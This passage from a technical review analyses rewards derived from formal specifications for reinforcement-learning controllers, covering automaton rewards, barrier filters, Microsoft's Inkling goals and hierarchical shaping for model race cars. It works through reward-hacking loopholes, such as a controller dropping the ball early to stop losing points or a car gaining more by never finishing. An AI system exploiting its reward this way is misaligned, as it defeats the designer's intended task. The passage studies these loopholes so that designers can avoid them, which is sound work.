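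Averaging causes a different problem. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that a policy can have high expected robustness because a few runs score very well, even if it often violates the specification. In the example with the goal and the obstacle, a cautious policy might score 0.02 on every run, while a bolder one might score 0.05 on eight runs out of ten and −0.05 on the other two. The bolder policy averages 0.03, so a learner that maximises the average should choose it, although it fails a fifth of the time. This is a small case of reward hacking with a reward made only from the specification, because high scores on some runs outweigh failures on others. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only as an additional measure.

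### A reward at every step

Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, deal with both the late score and the dependence on history. They translate the TLTL formula into a *finite-state predicate automaton*. It records the stage of the task, like the automata described earlier, but the conditions on its transitions are statements about measured quantities, so each condition has a margin at every moment. (Microsoft's industrial system, in the next section, extends this logic and automaton.)

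In their example, a robot moves on a plane with regions A, B and C and an obstacle D. It must visit A or B, then C, and always avoid D. The automaton's first state has a transition for reaching A or B, which leads to a state with a transition for reaching C. The automaton also has a *trap state* for runs that have broken the formula, for instance by entering D. At each step, the reward is the margin of whichever useful transition is closest to happening. This rewards the robot first for approaching the nearer of A and B, then for approaching C. As with the earlier automata, the learner receives the automaton's state along with its own, which removes the dependence on history.

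The method leaves out of the reward any conditions the robot can't control, such as a customer's arrival. If a transition depends only on such conditions, the robot loses reward for moving, so it learns to wait.

Taken as written, the reward can favour a robot that never enters A, a weakness similar to the one in the boat's lagoon. Suppose the robot waits just outside A, where the margin is −0.01. Over 500 steps it collects −5. If it enters A instead, the reward switches to the margin for C. If that margin starts at −3 and the robot closes the gap by 0.1 per step, it collects about −43 on the way. Li and colleagues call their design greedy and warn that it may fail when the automaton contains loops, which they suggest fixing with potential-based rewards. The waiting problem arises even without a loop, but it evidently didn't stop their robots from learning to move from stage to stage.

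### Control barrier functions

The reward encourages progress, while a separate filter prevents the robot from breaking the formula. It uses a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive wherever the robot is safe. For an obstacle, h can be the clearance. The filter requires that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a)·h(present state),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.25 and a clearance of 0.20, the robot must still have a clearance of at least 0.15 after the next step, and then at least 0.1125. It can keep approaching the obstacle but never reaches it. If the learned policy wants to move 0.08 closer, the filter finds the smallest correction that meets the condition, here 0.03 in the opposite direction.

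The automaton determines what counts as unsafe at each stage. The filter keeps the robot out of both C and D until the robot has visited A or B, and then blocks only D. In the 2019 method, the automaton handles the order of events, and each barrier deals only with the current stage. This is useful because barriers are hard to derive from a whole temporal formula. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) converts STL directly into barriers and has to leave out "until", "or" and nested temporal operators.

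The guarantee depends on the model used to predict the next state. Li and colleagues assume simple linear motion of the robot's hand, and the real arm must follow the planned path closely.

### Two robots make a hot dog

In the robot experiment, a Jaco arm grilled a sausage, put it in a bun and added ketchup, and a Baxter served the result when a customer was present. The automaton had 22 states for cooking and 8 for serving. Training, done entirely in simulation, took six hours for cooking and three for serving, and the policies then ran directly on the real robots.

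Li and colleagues trained each robot with and without barriers, and with and without a *knowledge base*, a list of general facts such as "the gripper cannot be both open and closed". Those facts removed impossible transitions from the automaton. The researchers ran each final policy 30 times with the plates and ketchup in random positions, and counted a run as a success if its robustness was positive.

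With barriers, the lowest barrier value stayed above zero throughout training, so the simulated robots never broke a safety rule. Without barriers, violations became less severe as the robots learned from penalties to avoid them, but safety was never guaranteed. Barriers also noticeably raised success rates, because protected robots didn't have to learn avoidance as well as cooking. They also explored for longer, since a violation ended the run. The knowledge base helped more with serving, whose automaton has more branches. Two imitation-learning methods, each given 200 demonstrations per robot, both failed at cooking.

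Even this reward was uninformative in places. The robot got no reward for approaching the grill switch, only for flipping it, so it took longer to learn that step than to learn simple reaching. As with the bread, the system inferred the positions of the sausage and the bun from those of the plates and the grill instead of tracking them, so dropping the sausage on the way would not have affected the score.

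### Monitors that pay as they go

*Do It for HER* (2026) notes that goals written as logical formulas still tend to produce rare rewards. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) criticize the 2017 method for the same reason, since it can't produce a score until the run is over. They propose a *quantitative reward monitor* instead, a small program that updates the score during the run.

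Each basic statement has a value from 0 to 1. For a cart-and-pole system, for instance, "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is upright and 0 when it leans beyond a set angle. "And" and "or" again take the minimum and maximum. For F, the monitor stores the highest value so far, and for G the lowest. At every step it outputs the formula's current value multiplied by a weight. If the robot violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all rewards with zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, so later successes can't make up for the violation.

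In 12 simulated environments, Adalat and Belardinelli compared this with hand-made rewards and with a Boolean monitor, which gives a reward only when the formula is fully true. They judged all three by a measure of task completion that the learner never received. The table gives the average over training, in percent, for six of the environments.

| Environment | Hand-made reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
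|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

The quantitative monitor had a higher average than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, all except Frozen Lake. The gain was large where the designer could measure progress smoothly, as in Acrobot. It was small in most of the grid worlds, where the quantitative monitor often used the same yes-or-no statements as the Boolean one. The hand-made reward still beat the quantitative monitor in nine environments, and in some of them it used information that the monitors didn't have.

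The win in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, means less than it seems. The completion measure runs from 0 at position −1.2 to 1 at the flag (position 0.5), so a car that sits at the bottom of the valley, near −0.52, already scores about 40 percent. An average of 42.3 percent probably means that few cars reached the flag.

The reward for this task also has a loophole. Adalat and Belardinelli give "eventually reach the goal" a weight of 50, and the monitor awards points at every step according to the car's closest approach so far. A car that once gets 98 percent of the way receives 49 points at every later step, even if it rolls back down. Reaching the flag ends the run and gives 50 points once, whereas stopping short with 100 steps left gives 4,900 points, or about 3,100 after discounting at their γ of 0.99. The formula is right, but rewarding its value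 at every step, rather than each increase in its value, gives the car more reward for never finishing. There is no sign that any car learned to do this, perhaps because so few got near the flag.

### Whether anyone measured reward hacking

None of these experiments measured reward hacking directly. To detect it, an experimenter needs to compare the reward a policy earned with an independent measure of whether the policy did the task. A high reward with poor task performance indicates hacking.

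For the toaster, Li and colleagues plotted only robustness, so we can't tell whether the policy that failed scored well on its own hand-made reward, which would be reward hacking, or badly, which would just be a failure to learn. The success rates in the hot-dog experiment come from the same specification that generated the reward, so a policy that exploited a mistake in the formula would have counted as a success.

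The hidden completion measure used by Adalat and Belardinelli is well suited to detecting reward hacking. They mark the cases in which learning settled on a policy although another reward led to higher completion. In Island Navigation, for example, the reward from the Boolean monitor levelled off after 71 episodes on average, but completion averaged 76 percent, against 97 percent with the hand-made reward. That pattern is consistent with hacking, but poor exploration would produce it too. Three of their environments come from DeepMind's Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test problems for unsafe behaviour. These three test for unsafe exploration and harmful side effects. The set also includes problems designed to test reward hacking, including a miniature boat race modelled on CoastRunners, but they didn't use those.

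## Industrial control from stated goals: Microsoft's Inkling

Li and colleagues' automaton-based reward requires a specification in temporal logic, which few process engineers have learned. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, present a simpler language in which engineers state goals with five verbs (reach, drive, avoid, minimize and maximize). Software translates the goals into a temporal logic formula, then an automaton, then a reward for every step. The goals are part of Inkling, the programming language of Microsoft's Bonsai, a platform for training industrial controllers in simulation.

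Zhao and Campos want to spare engineers "reward function hacking", by which they mean the engineer's own trial and error with reward formulas. The phrase usually means a controller exploiting its reward function. Their paper is mostly about convenience, and its most useful material on exploitation is in a short appendix of practical advice.

### Five verbs and their formulas

In Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1*, an engineer writes a specification for Moab, a small robot that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle. The specification has two goals: avoid letting the ball get farther from the centre than 80 percent of the plate's radius, and drive it into a small circle around the centre. The engineer also declares that the controller can measure the ball's position and velocity and can tilt the plate in two directions, but writes no reward.

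Changing the task is easy too. Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 3* adds a hole to the plate and a one-line goal to keep the ball at least a centimetre away from it. With a hand-written reward, the engineer would have to decide how to weigh avoiding the hole against reaching the centre. The new goal uses the distance to the hole, which the simulator supplies during training. The finished controller never receives that distance, so this approach works only because the hole doesn't move.

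The software translates each verb into a fixed formula:

| Goal | What the engineer asks for | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach | Get into a range as quickly as possible | F (in range) |
| drive | Get into a range as quickly as possible and stay there as much as possible | Gₖ F (in range) |
| avoid | Keep out of a range | Gₖ not-(in range) |
| minimize | Push a value as low as possible | Gₖ F (below upper bound) |
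| maximize | Push a value as high as possible | Gₖ F (above lower bound) |

The logic is *ETLTL*, which adds one operator to TLTL, the logic used in the toast task. The new operator, Gₖ, means "always, for the next k steps", where k is usually the number of steps left in the episode.

The formulas for drive, minimize and maximize are much weaker than the descriptions beside them. Gₖ F (in range) requires "eventually in range" to hold at every remaining step. At the last step "eventually" can only mean "now", so the formula is satisfied exactly when the system is in range at the end. Zhao and Campos likewise say their automaton accepts a run if it is in its accepting state when the episode ends. In a 250-step episode, a ball that first enters the circle at the last step satisfies the drive formula just as well as one that stays there from step 20. The formula doesn't express "as quickly as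 possible" or "stay there", so the reward has to supply both.

For the boat in the toy race, "reach the finish" becomes F finish, the version that allows 800 steps of circling. An engineer could fix that by making each training episode 250 steps long.

A `reach` goal ends the episode on arrival, so a ball that crosses the centre at full speed and then flies off the plate still satisfies it. That would suit a boat crossing a finish line, but the ball needs a `drive` goal.

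### Why the episode continues after the goal is met

The reward consists of robustness margins, which the software computes much as in the toast task. The margin is c − x when the goal is to minimize x below a bound c, and x − c when the goal is to maximize x above c. When several conditions must hold together, the software again uses the smallest margin, though Zhao and Campos plan to try smoother rules.

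For a target region, they write the margin as ‖x − A‖, where A is the region's centre. This can't be quite what they use, because it grows with distance from the centre and would reward the controller for moving away. They presumably mean the region's radius minus that distance, which is positive inside the region and negative outside it, as the rest of the method requires.

Li and colleagues' automaton ended the episode as soon as it reached its accepting state. That works for a robot serving a hot dog, but many industrial tasks have no natural end. Zhao and Campos give the example of maximizing profit while maintaining product quality. An engineer can specify an acceptable profit, but if training episodes ended there, the controller would never be rewarded for exceeding it. Zhao and Campos therefore add a *self-loop*, a transition from the accepting state back to itself, and call the result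 a *semi-finite state predicate automaton*.

At each step, the software does the following:

1. It checks whether the system's new state makes the condition on any transition true. If so, the automaton follows that transition, and the reward is the condition's margin.
2. Otherwise the automaton stays where it is, and the reward is the margin of the transition closest to happening.
3. In an accepting state with a self-loop, the reward is the margin of the loop's condition, such as "still in range".
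4. The episode ends if the automaton reaches an accepting state with no way out, if it enters a trap state, or if time runs out.

(The printed algorithm adds a margin twice at every step. That may be a slip, and it makes little difference as long as the cap described below applies to the total.)

Suppose a controller must bring an error below 0.25. At an error of 1.0 the margin is −0.75, at 0.20 it is 0.05 and at 0.08 it is 0.17. With 100 steps left, holding the error at 0.20 earns 5 points and holding it at 0.08 earns 17, so the controller still earns more by reducing the error after it meets the goal. If something knocks the ball out of the circle, the self-loop also allows the automaton to leave its accepting state and return to it later.

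### Failing early to stop losing points

Until the controller reaches its target, it usually receives a negative reward at every step. Dropping the ball breaks the avoid goal, which puts the automaton in its trap state and ends the episode, so the negative rewards stop. With 50 steps left at −1 each, a controller that throws the ball off at once scores 50 points more than one that keeps it on the plate without getting it any closer to the centre.

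A reward derived from a specification that forbids dropping the ball can therefore encourage dropping it. Zhao and Campos warn that an agent may enter the trap state early "just to avoid more negative step rewards". They don't describe a run where this happened or say how often it did, but such specific advice probably comes from experience.

The toy boat race could go wrong in the same way. With a penalty of 0.4 points per step, each ten-step lap of the lagoon loses 1 point overall. If the boat could end the race by sinking and had not yet found the finish line, it would score higher by sinking immediately than by circling.

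Zhao and Campos's remedy is a *terminal reward*. If an episode of T steps ends in a trap state at step t, the controller receives −2·(T − t). With 50 steps left at −1 each, failing immediately gives a total of −100, compared with −50 for lasting to the end. Delaying failure is better even when it is unavoidable: lasting another 20 steps and then failing gives −20 − 60 = −80.

This penalty is large enough only because Zhao and Campos also limit the reward for each step to between −2 and 2. Without a cap, a controller far from its target might lose 30 points a step, and failing early would again give a higher total reward. With the cap, the controller can lose at most 2·(T − t) by carrying on, so failing can at best tie. Discounting makes failure even less attractive, because it shrinks the future losses but not the immediate penalty. Zhao and Campos say a cap of 2 worked best for most practical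 problems, but they give no figures.

A controller that completes a reach goal early receives the opposite terminal reward, +2·(T − t). This is the most it could have earned by continuing the episode, so it loses no reward by finishing early. Adalat and Belardinelli's Mountain Car reward lacked this property.

The terminal penalty still only subtracts points for a violation, whereas the avoid formula allows none. With 100 steps remaining, a cautious policy that loses 0.2 points per step loses 20 in total. A bolder policy usually loses 10, but sometimes drops the ball at once and loses 200. The bolder policy has the higher average score if it drops the ball in fewer than about 5 percent of runs. An engineer who needs a lower failure rate than that can't get it from this reward alone.

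### Scaling the margins

Zhao and Campos automate the margin rescaling that Li and colleagues did by hand for their gripper. The software samples values of each variable from the simulator and divides the margin by the difference between the largest and smallest values.

Scaling makes different units comparable, but it doesn't account for which variable matters more. Suppose the sampled temperatures of a reactor span 200 K and the concentrations span 10 units. The reactor is 5 K above its safe limit, and its concentration is 4 units from a target with a tolerance of 0.25. The raw margins are −5 and −3.75, so the temperature sets the reward. After scaling, they are −0.025 and −0.375, so the concentration sets it. The overheating then has no effect on the size of the step reward, and little discourages it unless crossing the limit ends the episode and incurs the terminal penalty.

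They also make the reward rise twice as steeply inside the target region as outside it, to strengthen the incentive to enter. The effect is small when the target is small. Moab's plate has a radius of 0.1125 m, and the target circle in the experiment had a radius of 0.005 m. If distances are scaled by the plate's diameter, the reward per step is −0.48 for a ball at the rim and 0.022 for a ball at the exact centre, which the steeper slope raises to 0.044.

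### Measuring goal satisfaction

A total reward of −37 means nothing to a plant engineer. Bonsai therefore also reports how well the controller meets the stated goals, and Zhao and Campos define the measures in a second appendix. The *success rate* is the percentage of episodes in which the controller meets every goal. The *goal satisfaction rate* is a number from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial success, and each verb has its own formula:

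- For reach, it is 0 outside the target. Inside, it is 1 minus the distance from the target divided by the target's size, averaged over the dimensions.
- For avoid, it is the share of the episode's full length that the system spends outside the forbidden region.
- For drive, it is 1 − (steps outside the target × scaled distance) / (total steps).
- For minimize and maximize, it is 1 if the value reaches the acceptable range. Otherwise it falls as the average distance from that range grows.

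Bonsai's overall goal satisfaction is the average over all goals, so it can be high even when the controller is failing. For example, a ball might stay on the plate for the whole episode but never enter the circle, always at a scaled distance of 0.3. It would score 1 for avoid and 0.7 for drive, giving an overall satisfaction of 85 percent and a success rate of zero. The opposite can happen with a reach goal, because a system that only just enters the target succeeds but has a satisfaction rate close to 0.

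Microsoft points out that even a perfect controller would have a success rate below 100 percent in the tutorial with the hole. The simulator chooses starting positions and speeds at random, so the ball sometimes starts on top of the hole or heads for it too fast to stop. If a controller succeeds in 95 percent of episodes, the engineer has to look at the failures to learn whether any were avoidable.

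These measures are still more informative than the reward. If the reward is high and the success rate is low, the translation from goals to reward is probably faulty. If both are high and the machine still performs badly, the engineer most likely stated the wrong goals.

### Five applications

Zhao and Campos applied the method to five problems and report that the controllers achieved the stated goals. The amount of detail varies a lot:

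- Moab kept the ball within the 0.005 m circle, which covers about 0.2 percent of the plate's area.
- A tank controller filled a tank to any requested level from 5 to 95 percent without letting it overflow or run dry.
- A factory controller kept the cost per product below a set maximum without exceeding the available resources.
- A controller for a chemical reactor brought a concentration close to its reference value without letting the temperature pass its limit.
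- A drone controller gets a mention, but no description of its task and no results.

Two further runs gave good evidence that the self-loop keeps controllers improving after they meet a goal. In the first, Moab had to minimize the ball's distance from the centre, and any distance within 0.01125 m, a tenth of the plate's radius, was acceptable. Goal satisfaction reached 100 percent after 90,000 interactions with the environment, and the distance then kept falling. In the second, the reactor controller had to bring its concentration error below 0.25 and eventually reduced it to 0.08.

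The reactor is the most demanding of the tasks with published details. Its reaction produces heat, and above 400 K the reactor risks thermal runaway, in which it becomes uncontrollably hot. *Chemical Process Optimization Sample Bonsai Brain*, a Microsoft planning document by Feirstien, describes the set-up. The controller changes the coolant temperature every half minute for 90 simulated minutes, or 180 times. In that time, it must lower the concentration of unreacted material from 8.57 to 2.00 kmol/m³. The process is stable at the starting and final concentrations but unstable between them. If Zhao and Campos used the same units, the final error of 0.08 is about 1 percent of the change in concentration.

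Feirstien planned to compare the learned controller with a gain-scheduled PI controller, a conventional controller whose settings change with the operating conditions. According to the plan, the PI controller fails to prevent runaway when sensor noise exceeds 3 percent, so tests at 5 and 10 percent noise would have been informative. Microsoft's *Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor (CSTR) sample* also presents the task as a benchmark for comparing conventional and learned controllers, but Zhao and Campos give no such comparison.

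They don't compare their generated rewards with hand-written ones either, so their results can't show that stating goals works better, or even that it takes less effort. They also don't count unintended behaviours. It would have helped to run a simple experiment that trained Moab with the terminal reward switched off and counted how many controllers learned to throw the ball away. Without it, we can't tell how common early failure was or how completely the penalty prevented it.

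### A test at Shell

In *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Singh, Stolte and colleagues at Shell used the Bonsai platform with a hand-written reward instead of Inkling's goals. They wanted to maximize a simulated plant's output of a valuable hydrocarbon. The controller set 52 variables and had to keep 228 others within bounds. The reward was the output minus a penalty for violating those bounds, and the penalty grew during training.

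The median of ten runs on Bonsai was 9.15 tonnes a day, about 2 percent below the 9.35 found by a conventional optimiser. Singh and colleagues also wrote their own version, with a different learning algorithm and a simpler penalty. In that version, some solutions that violated the constraints still earned high rewards. The team had to filter them out, and the best remaining solution produced 8.84 tonnes a day.

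Inkling's goals might have prevented that, because under the smallest-margin rule extra output can't make up for a broken limit. But with 228 bounds, the reward would depend on only one at a time, which could make learning very slow. Nobody has published a run that shows whether either would happen.

### What became of Bonsai

Microsoft bought the start-up Bonsai in 2018. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Acquires AI Startup* (2018) quotes a Microsoft vice president who expected the platform to help build "any kind of autonomous system for control and calibration tasks". Zhao and Campos say that Bonsai included their goal language and the software behind it, so customers could use the method, but they don't say how many did.

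The platform lasted about five years under Microsoft. Mackie (2023) reported in *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* that in February 2023 the company laid off a four-month-old industrial team known internally as Project Bonsai. It is unclear how much this team overlapped with the people who ran the platform. Greener (2023) reported in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* that by October Microsoft had shut Bonsai down and was about to close a related simulation service.

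The press explanations for the closure concern business priorities. Mackie cites an unnamed source who claimed that Microsoft wanted projects that would earn money sooner, and Greener suggests that the company had shifted its attention to OpenAI's technology. Neither links the closure to how well the goal language worked. Anyone who wants to test the method now has to rebuild it from the paper and decide which sign the distance formula should have and whether each step's margin counts once or twice.

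## Model race cars: ranking safety, target and comfort in one reward

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost none on the rest. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their description of the bicycle circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

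Engineers still run into this problem. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naive shaping rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. Zhao and Campos's step rewards have this problem too, since they could make it worthwhile to drop the ball. Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, lets designers add guidance without changing which policy is best.

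### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, ideally higher for more promising states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original, or *base*, reward.

For the bicycle, Φ can be minus the distance to the goal in metres. If the designer rewards progress towards the goal but doesn't penalize moving away, a loop that goes 5 metres closer and 5 metres back earns +5, and a hundred loops earn 500. With the potential-based reward and γ = 1, the way out earns +5 and the way back earns −5, so the total is 0 however often the bicycle repeats the loop.

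The same cancellation works for any path. At γ = 1, the extra rewards over a run add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With discounting, the sum for a run of T steps is γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), and in a run that never ends the first term shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(start), which no policy can influence. The shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return, and the best policy stays the best. As Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, so does the whole ranking of policies by return.

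If episodes end, the potential has to be zero at the end. Suppose the base reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A timid bicycle always stops 100 metres short and waits for time to run out. A bold one arrives in half of its runs and falls over at the start in the other half. The base reward favours the bold one, 0.5 to 0. But without the zero rule the timid bicycle also gets 900 for its progress, and the bold one only 500 on average. If the designer sets Φ to zero whenever an episode ends, for whatever reason, both get 1,000 and the base reward decides. (It looks odd, because a bicycle that falls over at the start receives the whole 1,000 for falling.)

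Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary. Any extra reward of another form changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who wants to use one needs to know something about the environment.

The guarantee covers which policy is best but does not ensure that the learner finds it. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), a designer needs to know the task to choose the potential, and a poor choice can hinder training. Müller and Kudenko show that the benefit of shaping also depends on the base rewards and the learner's initial estimates of each action's value.

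### Seven rules for a model car

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, build the potential from a list of formal requirements. They call the method HPRS, and a longer journal version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), extends the tests from five simulated tasks to eight. As in Inkling, the engineer writes each requirement with a verb:

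- `ensure`: the condition must always hold. These are the safety requirements.
- `achieve` or `conquer`: the system must reach the condition once, or reach it and stay there. Every task has exactly one such requirement, the target.
- `encourage`: the condition should hold as often as possible. These are the comfort requirements.

The main example is a car on a walled track. It must never hit a wall (safety) and must complete a lap (target). The five comfort requirements are to stay near the middle of the track, drive at least 2.0 metres per second, drive at most 3.5 metres per second, steer gently and change the controls smoothly.

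In every state, each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The others score 1 when met and fall steadily to 0 at the worst possible violation, so the score for the lap is simply the fraction completed. The potential adds up all the scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of every requirement in a higher class:

Ψ(s) = Σ_φ [ Π_φ′ r(φ′, s) ] · r(φ, s),

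where r is the score, the sum runs over all requirements φ, and the product runs over the requirements φ′ that rank above φ. For the car, with S for safety, T for the target and C for the sum of the five comfort scores, this is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·C.

| Situation | S | T | C | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the lap done, fully comfortable | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Half the lap done, fully comfortable | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
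| Half the lap done, in a sharp bend | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Lap finished, fully comfortable | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Collision | 0 | any | any | 0 |

Comfort counts for little at the start of the lap and for more as the car nears the finish. A collision cancels all credit for safety, target and comfort. The reward for each step is R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), where the base reward R is 1 if the target condition holds in the new state and 0 otherwise.

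### When comfort conflicts with the target

A car has to steer sharply to get round a tight bend. In the table, the potential drops from 4.0 to 3.0 when the car enters the bend, so it loses 1 point, which it regains on leaving. Temporary discomfort therefore barely reduces the total reward, and the car gains reward overall because it also moves forward in the meantime.

A lasting loss of comfort can cancel out a gain in progress. If the car gets from 50 to 60 percent of the lap but permanently loses one of its five comfort points, the potential is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0, the same as before. The multiplication makes comfort depend on safety and progress, but it doesn't put progress strictly first. Each added comfort requirement also gives comfort as a class more weight, so the engineer still chooses weights by choosing how many requirements to write.

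Berducci and colleagues built one task around such a conflict. A cart has to carry a pole to a target area, but an obstacle hangs over the track, and an upright pole would hit it. The cart has to let the pole tilt, pass underneath and recover. With HPRS, it did so safely in 87 percent of runs, so comfort didn't stop it from reaching the target. A plain sum of the requirements with equal weights did slightly better, at 90 percent.

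### What the proof preserves

Berducci and colleagues prove that HPRS preserves policy optimality, meaning that the best policy under the shaped reward is also best under the base reward. The base reward depends only on reaching the target, so a jerky lap earns as much as a smooth one, and a collision lowers the reward only by preventing the car from finishing.

Suppose one driver finishes 95 percent of laps and crashes in the rest. Another finishes 90 percent and never crashes, but runs out of time 90 percent of the way through the others. The base reward is higher for the driver who crashes, 0.95 to 0.90, but the second driver is better under the ranking of requirements, which puts safety first. A shaping method that strictly preserved the base reward's best policy would therefore keep the driver who crashes.

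As written, HPRS doesn't strictly preserve it, because the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode and the proof doesn't account for how episodes end. With full comfort and γ = 1, and before subtracting the starting potential, a finished lap is worth 1 + 7 = 8 points, a timeout at 90 percent is worth 6.4 and a crash is worth 0. The driver who crashes averages 7.6 and the cautious one 7.84, so in this example the shaped reward correctly favors the cautious driver, a result the theorem would rule out.

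The discounting also differs from the proof, which assumes γ = 1. The published training settings have γ = 0.99, and the shaping term still lacks the γ that Ng and colleagues' formula requires. The total shaping reward of a run is then a weighted average of the potential over the run, minus the potential's starting value. Comfort along the way therefore raises the return, although under the theorem it shouldn't. This probably explains part of the comfort requirements' effect in the experiments. Shaping may also have contributed by steering a learner that never finds the exact optimum.

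### Eight simulated tasks

Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with each environment's hand-made reward and with four rewards computed from the same requirements. The first was the robustness of the whole formula, as in the toast task, and the second was STL robustness over a sliding window of recent states. The other two were weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. They trained ten policies per reward on each task and ran each policy 50 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe and reached the target.

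| Task | Hand-made reward | Whole-formula robustness | Equal weights | Ranked weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with obstacle | 78 | 0 | 90 | 78 | 87 |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 72 | 0 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99 | 45 | 40 | 43 | 96 |
| Two-legged walker, holes and obstacles | 29 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 85 |
| Car alone on a track | 74 | 32 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
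| Car following another car | 97 | 12 | 73 | 81 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 | 0 | 73 | 7 | 90 |
| Humanoid robot | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

HPRS is the only reward in the table that did not do very badly on any task. The fixed weights did well on some tasks and badly on others. On the four-legged robot, one reasonable-looking set of weights reached 73 percent and another reached only 7 percent. The sliding-window reward, which the table leaves out, reached 49 percent on the lander and zero everywhere else.

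The whole-formula reward mostly produced controllers that were safe but failed at the task. Its walkers stayed safe in 98 percent of runs on the rough course, and its humanoids in 99 percent, but neither ever reached the target. The comparison isn't quite fair to the method, because Li and colleagues had paired it with an algorithm that updates after whole runs. Berducci and colleagues instead used two algorithms that learn from individual steps, which suit it less. They also had to write their own versions of the rival methods.

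On the track, cars trained with HPRS finished about as often as cars trained with the hand-made reward, but they broke the safety rule in only 3 percent of runs, compared with 26 percent. When HPRS cars failed, they mostly ran out of time, which ranks as a less serious failure than breaking the safety rule.

On the humanoid task, HPRS did clearly worse than the hand-made reward by its own ranking, which puts reaching the target above comfort. Its humanoids reached the target in only 74 percent of runs, against 99 percent for the hand-made reward. Berducci and colleagues say HPRS comes within 5 percent of the best reward on every task, but they are comparing success rates weighted by comfort. HPRS led on that measure, 28 to 23 percent, because its humanoids moved more comfortably.

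All of these figures come from checking the requirements after each run, separately from the learner's reward, so they would reveal reward hacking unless the learner exploited a mistake in a requirement.

### Leaving out the comfort requirements

Berducci and colleagues tested the contribution of only one class of requirements, comfort, by removing it and training again. With the comfort requirements, the flat-ground walker kept its body level 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without them. For the car alone on the track, including them raised smooth control from 32 to 70 percent of the time and gentle steering from 8 to 27 percent.

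The paper concludes that comfort requirements helped in every task, which is true overall but leaves out some trade-offs. The solo car met its minimum speed 89 percent of the time without the comfort requirements and only 48 percent with them, while the share of time it stayed within its maximum speed rose from 36 to 99 percent. Every possible speed satisfies at least one of these limits, so the car satisfied both 25 percent of the time without the requirements and 47 percent with them. The car had mostly been too fast, and with the requirements it was too slow about half the time.

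The following car had to stay within a narrow band of distances from the leader. By the same arithmetic, it was in the band 46 percent of the time without comfort requirements and 45 percent of the time with them. Adding the requirements only moved its errors from one side of the band to the other.

The published results don't include success rates for the policies trained without comfort requirements, so we can't tell whether adding those requirements made the cars reach the target less often. The cause of the low collision rate is also untested, because no one removed the safety requirements or set the final potential to zero.

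### The two F1TENTH cars

Berducci and colleagues then ran policies trained in simulation on real F1TENTH cars, which are a tenth of normal size. Each car measured distances with a laser scanner, estimated its speed and chose a new speed and steering angle ten times a second. At 3.5 metres per second, a car travels 35 centimetres between decisions.

For the solo task, they trained on digital copies of two tracks, 21.25 and 51.65 metres long, and tested on the shorter one. For the following task, they trained and tested on a 13.5-metre track, where the simulated leader drove at 1.25 to 1.75 metres per second. During training they varied the steering strength, motor strength, top speed and sensor noise so that the policy wouldn't depend on exact simulator settings.

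The solo car completed a full lap smoothly, and the other car followed its leader at a comfortable distance. Pictures and a video document these demonstrations, but Berducci and colleagues don't report how many attempts, collisions or failed laps there were. At the preferred speeds, a lap of the short track takes only 6 to 11 seconds.

They also say the hierarchy of requirements made the move to real cars easier. This is plausible, because real steering can't follow the rapid, extreme commands that learned controllers often produce, and the comfort requirements more than doubled the time spent under smooth control. But they didn't report driving a real car with a policy trained on another reward, or without comfort requirements, so the claim is untested.

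### A strict order

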